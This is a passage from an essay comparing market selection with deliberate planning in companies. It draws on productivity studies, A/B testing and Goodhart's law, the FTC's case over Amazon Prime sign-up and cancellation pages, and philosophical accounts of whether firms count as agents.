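*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2005) used better data on closures, with 17,669 observations of American plants making eleven nearly uniform products, including white bread, cardboard boxes, concrete and ice. Over five years, about a fifth of the plants closed. Productivity in these industries rose by 5.1 per cent over a typical five-year period. Selection through openings and closures contributed about 1.35 percentage points of that, or roughly a quarter, much less than the 3.4 to 4.0 points from improvements within surviving plants.

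Foster and colleagues also chose simple products so that they could separate a plant's efficiency from the demand for its product, meaning how much it sold compared with other plants charging the same price. They knew both prices and physical quantities, whereas most studies measure productivity by revenue, which makes a plant that charges high prices look efficient even if it is wasteful. A plant with physical productivity one standard deviation higher was 1.2 percentage points less likely to close within five years, while a plant with demand one standard deviation higher was 5.0 points less likely to.

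Markets therefore select for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it. A plant might have high demand because its bread is better, it is near its customers or it has no local competitors. The estimate also partly reflects size, since a plant that sells far more at the same price is a bigger plant, and big plants seldom close. Even so, a wasteful plant may well outlast an efficient one if customers prefer its bread or cannot easily buy elsewhere.

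### How competition changes the survivors

Companies in competitive markets tend to be more productive, which weak selection does not obviously explain. Competition might close the bad plants, or it might force managers at every plant to cut waste. Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, compared these explanations using American concrete plants and found more support for managers cutting waste.

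Japan provides a more direct test, because its concrete producers may legally form regional cartels that set prices and share out orders. In *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity*, Imahie, Nishida and colleagues (2026) studied 34 local markets in Hokkaido, where many of these cartels broke down and re-formed between 1993 and 2004. They compared plants before and after a collapse with plants in markets where nothing had changed. Productivity rose by 14.3 to 19 per cent after a cartel collapsed. Almost all of the gain came from plants improving, rather than from bad plants closing or losing business to good ones.

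The plants that had been least productive improved most. They also cut their workforces, which suggests they had employed more people than they needed. Forming a cartel had no detectable effect on productivity, possibly because managers relax only gradually when they are unsure the cartel will last. Falling demand is one likely cause of cartel collapse, but the result held when Imahie and colleagues used expected demand to account for this.

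Such gains belong to the transmission term in Price's equation. People at a plant notice that their rivals are undercutting them and change how they work, whether by planning or by trial and error. This fits Yudkowsky's view that human intelligence produces most of the improvement, but it also means that competition, through the threat of failure, can change companies a lot even when few of them go bankrupt.

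### How long practices last

The transmission term can also be negative, as when companies stop using better practices they had adopted. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisits Indian weaving companies nine years after an experiment introduced better management practices at randomly chosen plants. Those plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used clearly more of them than the comparison plants did. Two of the most common explanations for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors had no time for it.

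Losing half of the practices in nine years works out at about 7.4 per cent a year. At that rate, a practice would have to make companies grow about 8 per cent a year faster than their rivals for selection to spread it from a small base. To hold on to half of an industry, it would need an advantage of about 17 per cent a year, which few practices can provide. But practices that managers choose for themselves may last longer than ones that came from an experiment, and an industry can also regain practices by copying.

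The plants that Foster and colleagues studied lost their advantages even faster. A plant that is more productive than its competitors keeps, on average, only 75 to 80 per cent of its lead from one year to the next, so a 10 per cent lead would shrink to about 3 per cent after five years. Some of this decline may be measurement error, since a plant that looks unusually productive in one census will tend to look more ordinary in the next. High demand lasted longer than high productivity, so selection has more time to act on it.

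### Copying between companies

Several of Yudkowsky's readers replied that practices can spread without companies reproducing, because existing companies can copy each other. This is the best reply to his argument about generations. In the earlier example, if 5 per cent of the companies without the practice adopt it each period, its share rises by another 2.4 percentage points, as much as selection adds with a 10 per cent advantage in growth. Companies in an industry can also copy each other many times within the life of a single company.

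But companies copy each other less than one might expect. A reader pointed out that few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control, the method promoted by the engineer W. Edwards Deming, between the 1930s and the mid-1980s. The reader who had called copying "likely" then said only that it "conceivably could be" happening. The Indian study supports the sceptic, since over nine years many practices spread between plants in the same company, but few spread between companies.

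Another reader cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats business plans, rather than companies, as what evolves. But business plans may change too quickly as they pass from one person to another for selection to improve them. Companies can pass on exact copies of software and documents, but a rival with a perfect copy of a company's manual would still lack the unspoken knowledge that Nelson and Winter thought most routines depend on.

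Copying also weakens selection among the companies themselves. A commenter on *The UFAI among us* remarked on the "massive lateral transfer of ideas" between companies. If rivals quickly adopt a profitable idea, its inventor soon stops growing faster than they do. The practices that spread are then those that managers notice, admire and can easily imitate, which need not be the most profitable. For example, a fashionable reorganisation could spread through an industry without improving any company's profits.

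### What one round of selection can do

Another reader accepted Yudkowsky's conditions for selection to build complex structures but argued that selection can matter without building anything. He imagined self-replicating robots with a separate circuit that can stop them from copying themselves. If one robot loses that circuit, its descendants soon outnumber all the others, which could be catastrophic even though selection has designed nothing.

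The same reasoning applies to simple traits of companies, such as how much their owners want to expand. Suppose that 1 per cent of an industry consists of companies whose owners reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the other owners are content to keep their companies the same size. If none of the owners change their minds, the expanding companies will make up half of the industry after about 48 years. Going from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes fewer than six doublings, or less than six bits. That is enough to make a rare type of company common, but far too little to specify a supply chain or an advertising campaign.

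Yudkowsky's objection therefore refutes the claim that market selection builds companies the way natural selection builds animals, but it doesn't show that selection is unimportant. If owners' attitudes to growth last for decades, selection can help explain why so much of the economy belongs to companies that try to grow. Their skill at growing, however, has to come mostly from the people who run them.

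## How targets and testing produce conduct nobody planned

Companies also run a faster kind of selection internally, on web pages, prices and phone scripts rather than on whole companies. Managers choose a measure, such as sales per visitor. Staff then try variations, and the company keeps the ones that improve the measure. One round can take as little as a week. Because staff judge each change by its effect on the measure, a company can end up treating customers in ways that no one there intended.

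### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to random groups and keeps the version that scores better on a chosen measure. For example, a company that wants more visitors to subscribe to its service might show each one, at random, a page with either a blue or an orange button. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything else. If one group subscribes more often than chance can explain, the button's color must be the reason.

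How small a difference the company can detect depends on the size of the groups. If a fraction p of visitors subscribe and each group has n people, then two identical pages will typically differ by about

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

If 2 per cent of people subscribe and each group has 1,000 people, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.6 percentage points between the groups. With a million people in each group, the figure is 0.02 points. A large shop can therefore easily detect a change that raises subscriptions from 2 to 2.1 per cent, while a small shop cannot. Small gains also compound, so twenty changes that each raise subscriptions by 1 per cent raise them by 22 per cent together.

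Companies such as Amazon, Google and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of tests a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the method by Kohavi, Tang and Xu. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, by Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, puts the cost of one more test at close to zero. In *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*, Kohavi reported that staff at Microsoft's search engine Bing finished about 300 tests a week, or more than 15,000 a year.

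Company failures happen far too slowly to match this, supplying at most about one bit of selection every 20 years. A test supplies one bit if it reliably picks the better of two versions when either could have won. If only one in a hundred of Bing's tests did that, they would still supply about 150 bits a year, roughly 3,000 times as much as company failures.

Testing also meets several of the conditions that Yudkowsky thought companies fail to meet. Software can be copied exactly, the winning version can go to every customer at once, and the next test starts from that version. But people still have to think up the versions, and even a long series of tests on small details such as button colours will not move a company into a different business, such as from bookselling to cloud computing.

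A test also shows which version won but not why, as Kohavi warned. A new page might win because customers find it clearer, or because more of them subscribe by mistake.

### The gym chain's phone menu

A commenter on *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, a LessWrong post about AI, used an invented gym chain called "SF Fitness" to show how far this process can go. About half the chain's revenue comes from members who pay every month but have not visited in quite a while, and who must get through a confusing phone menu to cancel. The commenter doubted that a chief executive would ever have asked for such a menu, and suggested another way it could have come about.

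The chief executive sets a target for customer-service time per month of membership, and some employees' bonuses or status depend on it. These employees add a simple phone menu so that people who only want the opening hours need not speak to anyone and other callers reach the right department. Staff then test which options, in which order, save the most time. The chief executive also sets a target for the share of members who cancel each month, which makes staff more likely to reverse a menu change if it increases cancellations. After many rounds of testing, the menu has many layers, is confusing and is very good at stopping people from cancelling, although nobody decided to make it that way.

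Both targets are reasonable, but a caller who gives up halfway helps meet both, because the call uses no staff time and the caller remains a member. Each change can also look harmless, such as moving "membership" from the second option to the fifth, but twenty changes that each cut cancellations by 3 per cent would together cut them by 46 per cent.

### Goodhart's law

The phone menu illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure. Before SF Fitness had a target for cancellations, a low rate was decent evidence that members liked the gym. But staff can lower the rate by pleasing members or by obstructing them, and both count equally toward the target.

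Which of these the company ends up doing depends on what its staff can easily vary. Suppose each change they try has two separate effects on cancellations, one from pleasing members and one from obstructing them, and that both effects are random, independent and zero on average. If the effects follow bell curves, the share of any improvement that comes from pleasing members is, on average,

variance of pleasing / (variance of pleasing + variance of obstructing)

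If obstruction varies three times as much as pleasing does, its variance is nine times as large, so nine-tenths of the improvement comes from obstruction. The share is probably higher for a phone menu, because rearranging the options can easily frustrate callers but barely improves the gym.

One remedy is to watch a second measure. Bing's engineers described a test that put extra links in advertisements to raise revenue per user without harming key measures of how people used the site. Revenue rose but those measures got worse, probably because the bigger advertisements took up too much of the page. The engineers then showed fewer advertisements per search, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no measurable harm to users.

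If Bing had tracked only revenue, it would have counted the first version as a success. But a second measure helps only if it captures the harm, and the bad menu at SF Fitness improved two measures. The same problem can affect sales quotas, as it did at the bank Wells Fargo, and the user ratings that AI developers use to train their models.

### Would a scheming chief executive do better?

The LessWrong author was not persuaded by the gym example. Companies routinely use dark patterns, designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make, and in the author's view many do so deliberately. Targets and tests may simply keep the purpose out of written records. Even where nobody intends the result, the author argued, the company would do at least as well if someone in charge aimed at it directly, since they could skip much of the testing. On this view, a company can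 take a wide range of actions, but a single chief executive chooses among them better than the company as a whole does.

The commenter thought that almost all of a company's optimisation comes from many people trying things and doing more of what works. A chief executive's private plan may well be better than the official one, but neither explains most of what the company does. In the commenter's view, this makes companies much better than individuals at gaining resources for themselves, but worse at bringing about arbitrary outcomes.

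The commenter had also worked at a start-up where one of the founders copied rivals' tricks for getting money out of customers as closely as possible. The tricks sometimes worked, but mostly they drove customers away and brought in little revenue. This is one person's recollection, and it is evidence against copying tricks without testing them, not against a chief executive who knows the goal and tests different ways of reaching it.

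The commenter and the author then moved closer together. The commenter accepted that a mixture of planning and testing works best, but thought it should be mostly testing. The author pointed out that someone has to decide to hire people and let them try things, and that thinking explicitly about a company's strategy should help if done correctly and at the right level of generality. The commenter agreed, but added that a lot depended on what the right level was. Another reader saw the disagreement as a test of LessWrong's whole outlook, which puts careful models of a problem ahead of trial and error.

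They were arguing about both which method gets better results and whether anyone intends the results that companies get. A company could rely almost entirely on testing while its managers knew exactly what they wanted the tests to find. Usually only internal records show what the managers knew, and those records tend to become public through lawsuits. *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*, in Transport Topics, mentions that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sued a real gym chain, LA Fitness, for making it hard to cancel. The FTC's case against Amazon has produced a detailed public record.

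### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a membership that includes fast delivery and streaming video. In 2023 it cost $139 a year or $14.99 a month, and its fees brought in $25 billion a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and then making it hard for them to cancel.

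From 2016 until the spring of 2023, a member cancelling on a computer needed at least six clicks to get through four pages and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to join. The "End Membership" button only opened a process that Amazon internally called Iliad. Its pages reminded members of their benefits, offered them other payment plans, and repeatedly invited them to stay. Most of the buttons and links took members out of the process without cancelling their membership.

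The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) quotes an internal document stating that the goal of Iliad, Amazon's cancellation menu, was to improve the company's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel". The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. Cancellations fell by 14 per cent at one point after its launch, according to Inverse's *Are You Sure?*, which drew on Business Insider's report of internal documents.

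Some people change their minds about cancelling when they see a cheaper plan, so the 14 per cent fall does not show how many members were persuaded to stay and how many gave up trying to cancel. The district court noted evidence on both sides. Many members who started to cancel but did not finish used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days, and some had left the page without choosing to stay. But Amazon offered evidence that customers could easily find and complete the cancellation process, that other subscription services had similar processes, and that people could also cancel by phone, email or online chat.

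ITIF (2023), a technology think tank, called the complaint "weak tea" because its main evidence was four extra clicks. A count of clicks is weak evidence of manipulation, but the internal records about joining Prime are stronger.

### Clearer sign-up pages that Amazon dropped

During checkout, Amazon showed shoppers a page with a large orange button that read, in one version, "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it enrolled them in Prime. To decline, they had to click a less conspicuous link. In 2018, staff on a project called Lucent tested clearer designs on a small share of American customers. They changed the button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and the link to "No Thanks", and stated the price and automatic renewal outside the small print. The FTC alleged that these changes reduced subscriptions and that the Prime department then ended the project. The public version of its complaint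 omits the figures for the drop.

Two Amazon departments disagreed about how to handle unintended Prime sign-ups. Amazon judged the Prime department largely by subscriber numbers, while the Shopping Design department got credit for removing customer "frustrations". When their executives met in September 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. Shopping Design had no authority to change Prime's pages, so it took the dispute to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president who oversaw both departments. According to the FTC, he told the Prime department in June 2019 to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups".

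In 2020 Prime staff argued that the tests were part of the problem. The tests compared every new design with the existing page by counting sign-ups and paying members. Someone who had joined by accident counted as much as someone who wanted to join, so a clearer page looked like a loss even if it lost only people who had never meant to subscribe. Staff proposed considering customers' trust as well. Amazon introduced a clearer page that September, subscriptions fell, and by November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals. The FTC alleged that Neil Lindsay, then in charge of Prime, and Jamil Ghani, a vice president under him, decided to return to the old design permanently.

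Amazon tested clearer designs in 2018, decided against them in 2019, and introduced and withdrew them in 2020. In 2021, after the FTC began investigating, it decided to change how customers joined and cancelled Prime. Yuan (2025), in *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*, reports that a former Amazon researcher testified that the company had also made Prime's marketing clearer in response to the FTC's scrutiny. The FTC's summary describes the period more simply, as four experiments with clearer designs between 2018 and 2021 that Amazon undid each time.

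Amazon disputed the FTC's account of what its managers knew. Several employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined by accident. The three executives in the lawsuit testified that they worked constantly to improve customers' experience, and none of them thought the designs deceptive. But one internal document called unintended enrolment "an unspoken cancer", and Amazon's own surveys found that many people who cancelled had not meant to sign up.

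### What the court decided and what Amazon paid

On 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by collecting customers' billing details before telling them Prime's terms. He left a jury to decide whether Amazon disclosed those terms clearly, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. The parties settled on 25 September, in the first week of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict.

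The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) set out a $2.5 billion settlement, under which Amazon had to pay a $1 billion penalty and put $1.5 billion into a fund for customers. Customers who joined Prime through the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025, and used it no more than three times in any year, were to get their fees back automatically, up to $51. Others who had used it little could file claims. Amazon had 16 months to complete the payments, and any money left over goes back to the company.

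The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the fund comes to about $43 each. The whole $2.5 billion equals a tenth of one year's Prime fees, or 33 hours of Amazon's sales, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Amazon and its executives neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from a few stated findings. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025).

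Amazon deliberately built its cancellation process to keep people who were trying to leave, even if it hoped to persuade them rather than wear them down. This supports the LessWrong author's point that companies often choose such designs openly. The sign-up page, by contrast, is closer to an unplanned result that managers noticed and kept. The public record does not show that anyone designed it to enrol people by mistake, but if the FTC's account is right, senior managers heard repeatedly that it was doing so and kept it because clearer versions brought in fewer subscribers.

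Neither part of the case shows whether planning or testing gets better results. Iliad apparently reduced cancellations, but nobody compared it with a process developed through testing alone. On the sign-up page, the tests the FTC described mainly gave managers a reason not to fix a problem they already knew about.

### Responsibility for results nobody planned

If SF Fitness's menu developed by accident, nobody is to blame for designing it, though the chief executive might be blamed for setting careless targets. Once a manager with the power to fix the menu learns what it does, leaving it in place is a decision, and the manager can no longer blame the process that produced it. Employees who report the problem but cannot change the menu are not responsible in the same way.

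Chun reasoned similarly about Lindsay and Ghani. Their lawyers argued that the two were not liable because they had no authority over Prime when Amazon set up the disputed pages, and because many teams shared authority over it. Chun rejected both arguments because someone who controls an unlawful scheme for years can be liable without having started it or been the only person in control. If Amazon had broken the law, the two executives would be personally liable. Chun left Grandinetti's liability to the jury, because Prime did not report to him directly until 2021 and about 30,000 people worked under him. The case against him was later dropped.

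Making liability depend on knowledge could encourage managers not to find out. The FTC alleged that when an Amazon programme manager raised concerns in a message to many colleagues, a vice president replied that "it's not appropriate to have this conversation over email". The legal test that Chun applied partly addresses this problem. The FTC had to show only that an executive had authority over the conduct and either knew that it misled customers, was recklessly indifferent to whether it did, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided learning the truth. It did not have to prove that the executive intended to defraud.

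## When a selected process counts as an agent

In Alchian's example of rising wages, an industry appears to respond to the cost of labour although no company in it changes anything. Appearing to act for a purpose is therefore not enough to make something an agent. Meeting the textbook definition that Kuipers used is not enough either, because even a thermostat meets it.

Selection and planning can produce the same conduct in different ways. Selection keeps whatever has already worked, while an agent chooses an action because of what it expects the action to bring about. Suppose a government announces that it will ban petrol cars in ten years. Selection among carmakers won't respond to the ban until some of them start to lose money, but a planner can begin designing electric cars tomorrow. Companies keep routines that survived earlier years, but they also employ people who can learn of the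 ban and plan for it.

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for agency, which can be tested on natural selection, a market, a company and a person. A criterion is too strict if it excludes people and probably too loose if it includes natural selection.

### Predicting conduct by assuming goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that something counts as an agent, whatever is inside it, if we can predict its behaviour well enough by taking the intentional stance towards it. This means assuming that it has beliefs and desires, working out what it would rationally do, and predicting that it will do that. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) quotes Dennett's standard that an agent must be "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. A volcano does not qualify, because physics predicts eruptions better than any guess about what the volcano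 wants.

A person easily qualifies as an agent. If we know that someone wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen, we can predict that they will probably go there, even if we know nothing about their brain.

Treating organisms as agents is often useful, but treating natural selection itself as one works badly. Gardner (2019) defends treating organisms as agents partly because people are good at solving problems about agents with goals. Biologists who think this way notice patterns they would miss if they could think only about gene frequencies. But anyone who assumed that natural selection itself wanted species to survive would wrongly expect it to spread Yudkowsky's "Frodo gene", which would save the whole species.

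Markets are also poor candidates for agency. If we assume that a market "wants" to supply goods cheaply, we correctly predict that efficient producers often displace wasteful ones, but we get Blume and Easley's example wrong, because there the efficient specialists disappear. Prices and reinvestment explain both outcomes without attributing beliefs or desires to the market.

The intentional stance works much better for companies. Someone who assumed that Amazon wanted Prime subscribers would have predicted that it would withdraw a sign-up page that reduced their number. However, the company is not always the best unit to treat as the agent, and assuming goals for Amazon's departments predicts more. Amazon judged the Prime and Shopping Design departments by different measures, so we could also have predicted that they would quarrel.

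List bases his argument that corporate agents are real on the success of such explanations. Economists' theory of the firm treats companies as rational actors, and some theories of international relations treat states the same way. If we cannot explain what companies do without assuming that they have goals, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that they do have them, just as we have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. He even suggests that a profit-maximising company may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational actor better than any human does.

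This argument depends on whether we need goals to explain what companies do. If Friedman was right that competition alone makes companies act as if they maximised returns, economists could describe the selection and leave out the goals. If he was wrong, as the models in which profit maximisers go bankrupt suggest, the theory of the firm is less successful than List needs it to be. Everyday explanations, such as that Amazon wanted subscribers, support List better.

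List also treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what agency is. For him, an agent must have internal states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) contains an example that shows why this matters. Portia spiders take detours around obstacles when hunting, even if they lose sight of their prey, and they appear to study the ground before setting out. But experiments found no planning. The spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Someone who assumed it had a plan would often predict its path correctly but misunderstand how it found the way.

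### Unity of purpose

Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes the process of evolution from its products. The process has no goal, but an organism it produces can still behave in a goal-directed way, as a swallow does when it flies south. According to Robert Wilson's review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks that describing many products of selection as agents is well justified, but that describing selection itself this way is often misleading. By the same reasoning, companies that survive market selection might be agents even though market selection itself is not.

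To count as agents, companies would still need what Okasha calls unity of purpose. An organism has it if its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, which for organisms is leaving descendants. Some organisms lack it in part. Certain male fruit flies carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy all the sperm that carry a Y. This benefits that X chromosome but harms the fly by leaving it with far fewer working sperm. An ant infected with a parasite called the lancet liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs this to complete its life cycle, so the ant's behavior can't be explained by a goal of its own.

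Companies can have both problems. If Krugman was right about Lehman Brothers and AIG, their executives used those companies much as the fluke uses the ant. Amazon's dispute over Prime looks more like the case of the fly, because two parts of the company were working toward different goals. Organisms suppress internal conflict in ways such as dividing chromosomes fairly between sperm cells. Companies try to suppress it with audits, budgets, shared bonuses and dismissal, which work better in some companies than in others.

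Wilson objects that people have plenty of inner conflict and still count as agents, so unity must be a matter of degree. Okasha also allows for minor conflicts. Wilson adds that we can usually keep describing an organism as an agent if we enrich the description. For example, some plants carry genes that make them male-sterile, and we could say that such a plant "tolerates" these genes. But then we could also say that a company tolerates employees who embezzle from it, and the unity criterion would no longer exclude much.

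According to Wilson, Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble superorganisms, because the selfish interests of members usually undermine the group's unity. Few companies are as unified as an ant colony, since their employees have families, other ambitions and the option of working elsewhere.

Okasha also separates a behaviour's goal from its function, the benefit that made it spread. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to light. Their goal, in the sense of what they keep steady, is the amount of light around them, but the movement's function is probably to avoid predators. Similarly, the staff who adjusted SF Fitness's phone menu aimed for shorter calls and fewer cancellations, but the menu lasted because it kept absent members paying. Someone who mistakes the function for the goal will conclude that the staff set out to trap people.

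The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called a similar habit among biologists "Darwinian paranoia". *Agential thinking* recounts that Dennett considered this brilliant propaganda against a useful way of thinking, with neither good examples nor an extended argument behind it. Companies provide better examples than Dennett found in biology, because they do sometimes scheme, and an outsider who sees only the phone menu cannot tell whether the company is scheming in that case.

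### A board that contradicts itself

List and Pettit look for agency in how a group reaches its judgements. For them, a group agent is a group whose decision procedures give it beliefs and aims that nobody can infer by examining each member separately. Their central example usually involves a court, but it applies equally well to a company's board.

Suppose three directors have agreed to buy a smaller rival if its price is fair and regulators will allow the purchase, and otherwise not to buy it. They vote as follows:

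| Director | Is the price fair? | Will regulators allow it? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. By majority vote, the board holds that the price is fair, that regulators will allow the purchase, and that it should not buy, which breaks its own rule. This happens because different majorities support the two premises, and only Ana is in both.

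If each director decided both premises by tossing a coin and then applied the rule correctly, the board would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent of the time. For a very large board, the figure approaches 25 per cent. Boards whose directors share their evidence before voting probably contradict themselves less often.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem for courts in 1986, though *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) gives a more extreme case. Three people who own the company they work for consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each owner thinks two of these conditions are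 met, but each rejects a different one. A majority therefore accepts each condition, while all three owners reject the sacrifice. If the company follows the majority view on each condition, it will do something that none of its owners supports.

A board in this position can let the majority decide every question and accept the contradiction. To be consistent, it has to overrule the majority on at least one question. It can follow the votes on the premises and buy the rival, although two of the three directors oppose the purchase. Or it can refuse to buy and reject a premise, for example by declaring the price unfair although two directors think it is fair. Requiring unanimity would avoid the problem, but the board could then decide very little.

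The problem is hard to escape because decisions accumulate. In January the board might tell its bank that the price is fair, and in March it might tell shareholders that regulators will approve the purchase. If it then votes in May not to buy, it has to explain why it is ignoring what it said earlier. Pettit argues that any group that keeps making judgements will eventually face a question that its own past answers have already settled, even if its members disagreed on the reasons for those answers.

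In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this is not just a defect of majority voting. When questions depend on each other as these do, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for any consistent views that the members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every question in the same way.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

A board that votes only on the premises gives up the third condition, because it counts the directors' opinions about price and regulators but ignores their opinions about whether to buy.

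Pettit takes this as evidence that such a group has a mind of its own. To find out whether the company is for the purchase, we need to know its earlier decisions and the procedure that connects them. We cannot find out by asking its directors whether they are for it. List explains that the members' views on all the questions together may still determine the group's views, but their views on one question do not determine the group's view on that question. Pettit uses "mind" to mean something that forms judgements, keeps them consistent and acts on them, and he denies that this requires a collective consciousness.

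Natural selection fails this criterion because it has no members who make judgements. A market has such members but no procedure for reaching a joint decision. Traders remove some contradictions. If a share costs more in London than in New York, they buy it in New York and sell it in London until the prices meet. But nobody acts on behalf of the market. A person is not a group, but clearly meets List's general conditions for agency.

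### The individualist reply

Individualists answer that the procedure consists of people too. The directors voted, a chair counted the votes, and somebody wrote the rule. These facts explain why the board decided to buy, and a corporate mind would add nothing to the explanation. A result that most members dislike is not a sign of a mind either, since an election with three candidates can produce a winner whom most voters like least.

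The directors also know how the procedure works and can exploit it. Suppose the board votes only on the premises. Ben opposes the purchase because he expects regulators to block it, but he can see that the others will outvote him on that. So he votes that the price is unfair, which he does not believe. Carla, who does believe it, votes the same way, and the purchase fails. The minutes record a judgement that the price is unfair, although two of the three directors think it is fair. Anyone who treats the board as a single reasoner will look for evidence that persuaded it the price was too high, and there may be none, because the judgement resulted from Ben's tactical vote.

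This is a good objection to explaining everything a company does at the level of the company, but the company's judgement may still have an effect of its own. Once the minutes record the price as unfair, the company's negotiators will act on that, whatever Ben privately thinks. List also accepts that members can disagree and struggle for power, but he thinks this does not count against group agency as long as we still need group agency to explain what the group does overall.

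In a related view from economics, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm in 1976 as a legal fiction that connects many contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders and customers. They compared its behaviour to that of a market, where an outcome emerges from people with conflicting aims. They wrote that many people mistake organisations for persons, though few make that mistake about the wheat market.

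The contract view explains why executives sometimes enrich themselves at their company's expense, which is puzzling if the company is a single agent. But the comparison with the wheat market goes too far. A board can resolve to close a factory, and its managers have the authority to carry this out, while no one can make such a decision for the wheat market. This authority largely comes from contracts, as a defender of the contract view could point out, but contracts that set up a central decision procedure produce something much more like an agent than contracts to buy and sell wheat do.

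Philosophers are still debating this. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist. She contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals align their intentions.

There is also a practical argument for treating companies as agents. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet no one bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. List argues that we could fill such gaps by holding the company itself responsible, for instance through its assets or licence to operate.

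That may be good policy, but it doesn't require the company to be an agent. A large fine gives shareholders a reason to demand safer procedures even if the company is only a set of contracts. Sloppiness is also odd evidence for agency, because it suggests that nobody had organised the company well enough to pursue any goal, including safety, consistently.

### Agency in separate parts

We can also judge a system by dividing agency into capacities and asking where each one comes from. An agent needs goals, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and the means to carry out its plans. A human being normally has all of these, but they can also be divided among several people or systems. A driver who follows a navigation app chooses the destination and drives, while the app plans the route. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies nearly everything except the goals, which are the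 patient's.

Companies routinely divide up these capacities. The board might set the goal, sales staff might notice that customers are leaving, a consultancy might draw up a plan, and employees might carry it out. Money is an especially flexible means because a company can exchange it for almost any other capacity.

Whether a selected process counts as an agent depends on whether its goals, knowledge, plans and means to act are connected. Amazon's Shopping Design department, for example, knew about unintended Prime sign-ups but had no power to change the pages that caused them. The people in a town have all of these parts, but the town does not act as one agent unless something like a council brings them together. Natural selection has no goals or plans, although genomes store a kind of information about past environments. Market prices carry information about what is scarce, but the goals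 and plans belong to the traders.

Dividing agency this way also gives the term "proto-agent" a definite use. If a company's engineers know about a danger but its planners never hear about it, the company has every capacity on the list, yet it acts as if it were unaware of the danger. Borrowing capacities can also bring in the goals of the people who supply them. For example, consultants who hope for another contract have a reason to recommend a plan that needs more consulting. If the consultants do all the planning, it is not obvious whether the agent is the company alone or the company and its consultants together.

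### How the four things compare

| | Does assuming goals improve prediction? | Does it have unity of purpose? | Does it have a procedure for joint judgements? | Does it have goals, awareness, planning and means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Rarely | No, though many organisms do | No | No goals or planning |
| A market | Sometimes, but prices and reinvestment explain more | No, its traders have conflicting aims | No | Its traders do, but nothing joins them into one agent |
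| A company | Often, though its departments or executives may predict more | Partly, and it varies between companies | Usually, through its board and managers | Usually, but sometimes badly connected |
| A person | Yes | Mostly | Does not need one, not being a group | Yes |

On every criterion, companies are closer to people than markets are. But a small company run by its founder would score well in every column mainly because the founder does. The table therefore doesn't settle whether the agency belongs to the company, and it gives little evidence of how much of a company's conduct comes from selection instead.

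### Tests that would separate selection from planning

Selection by profit alone cannot make a company adapt before it loses money. Amazon decided to change Prime's pages during the FTC's investigation, four years before the settlement, while the old pages were still bringing in subscribers. Hokkaido's concrete plants are a more mixed case. They became more efficient without waiting for bankruptcy, but only after their cartels collapsed, even though they could have cut unnecessary jobs and kept the savings earlier.

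Adapting early does not prove that a company is an agent. Some companies will change in the right direction by luck, and preparing for new laws can be a routine that survived because it worked before. The test is most informative when the threat is unlike anything the company has met and many companies facing it can be compared.

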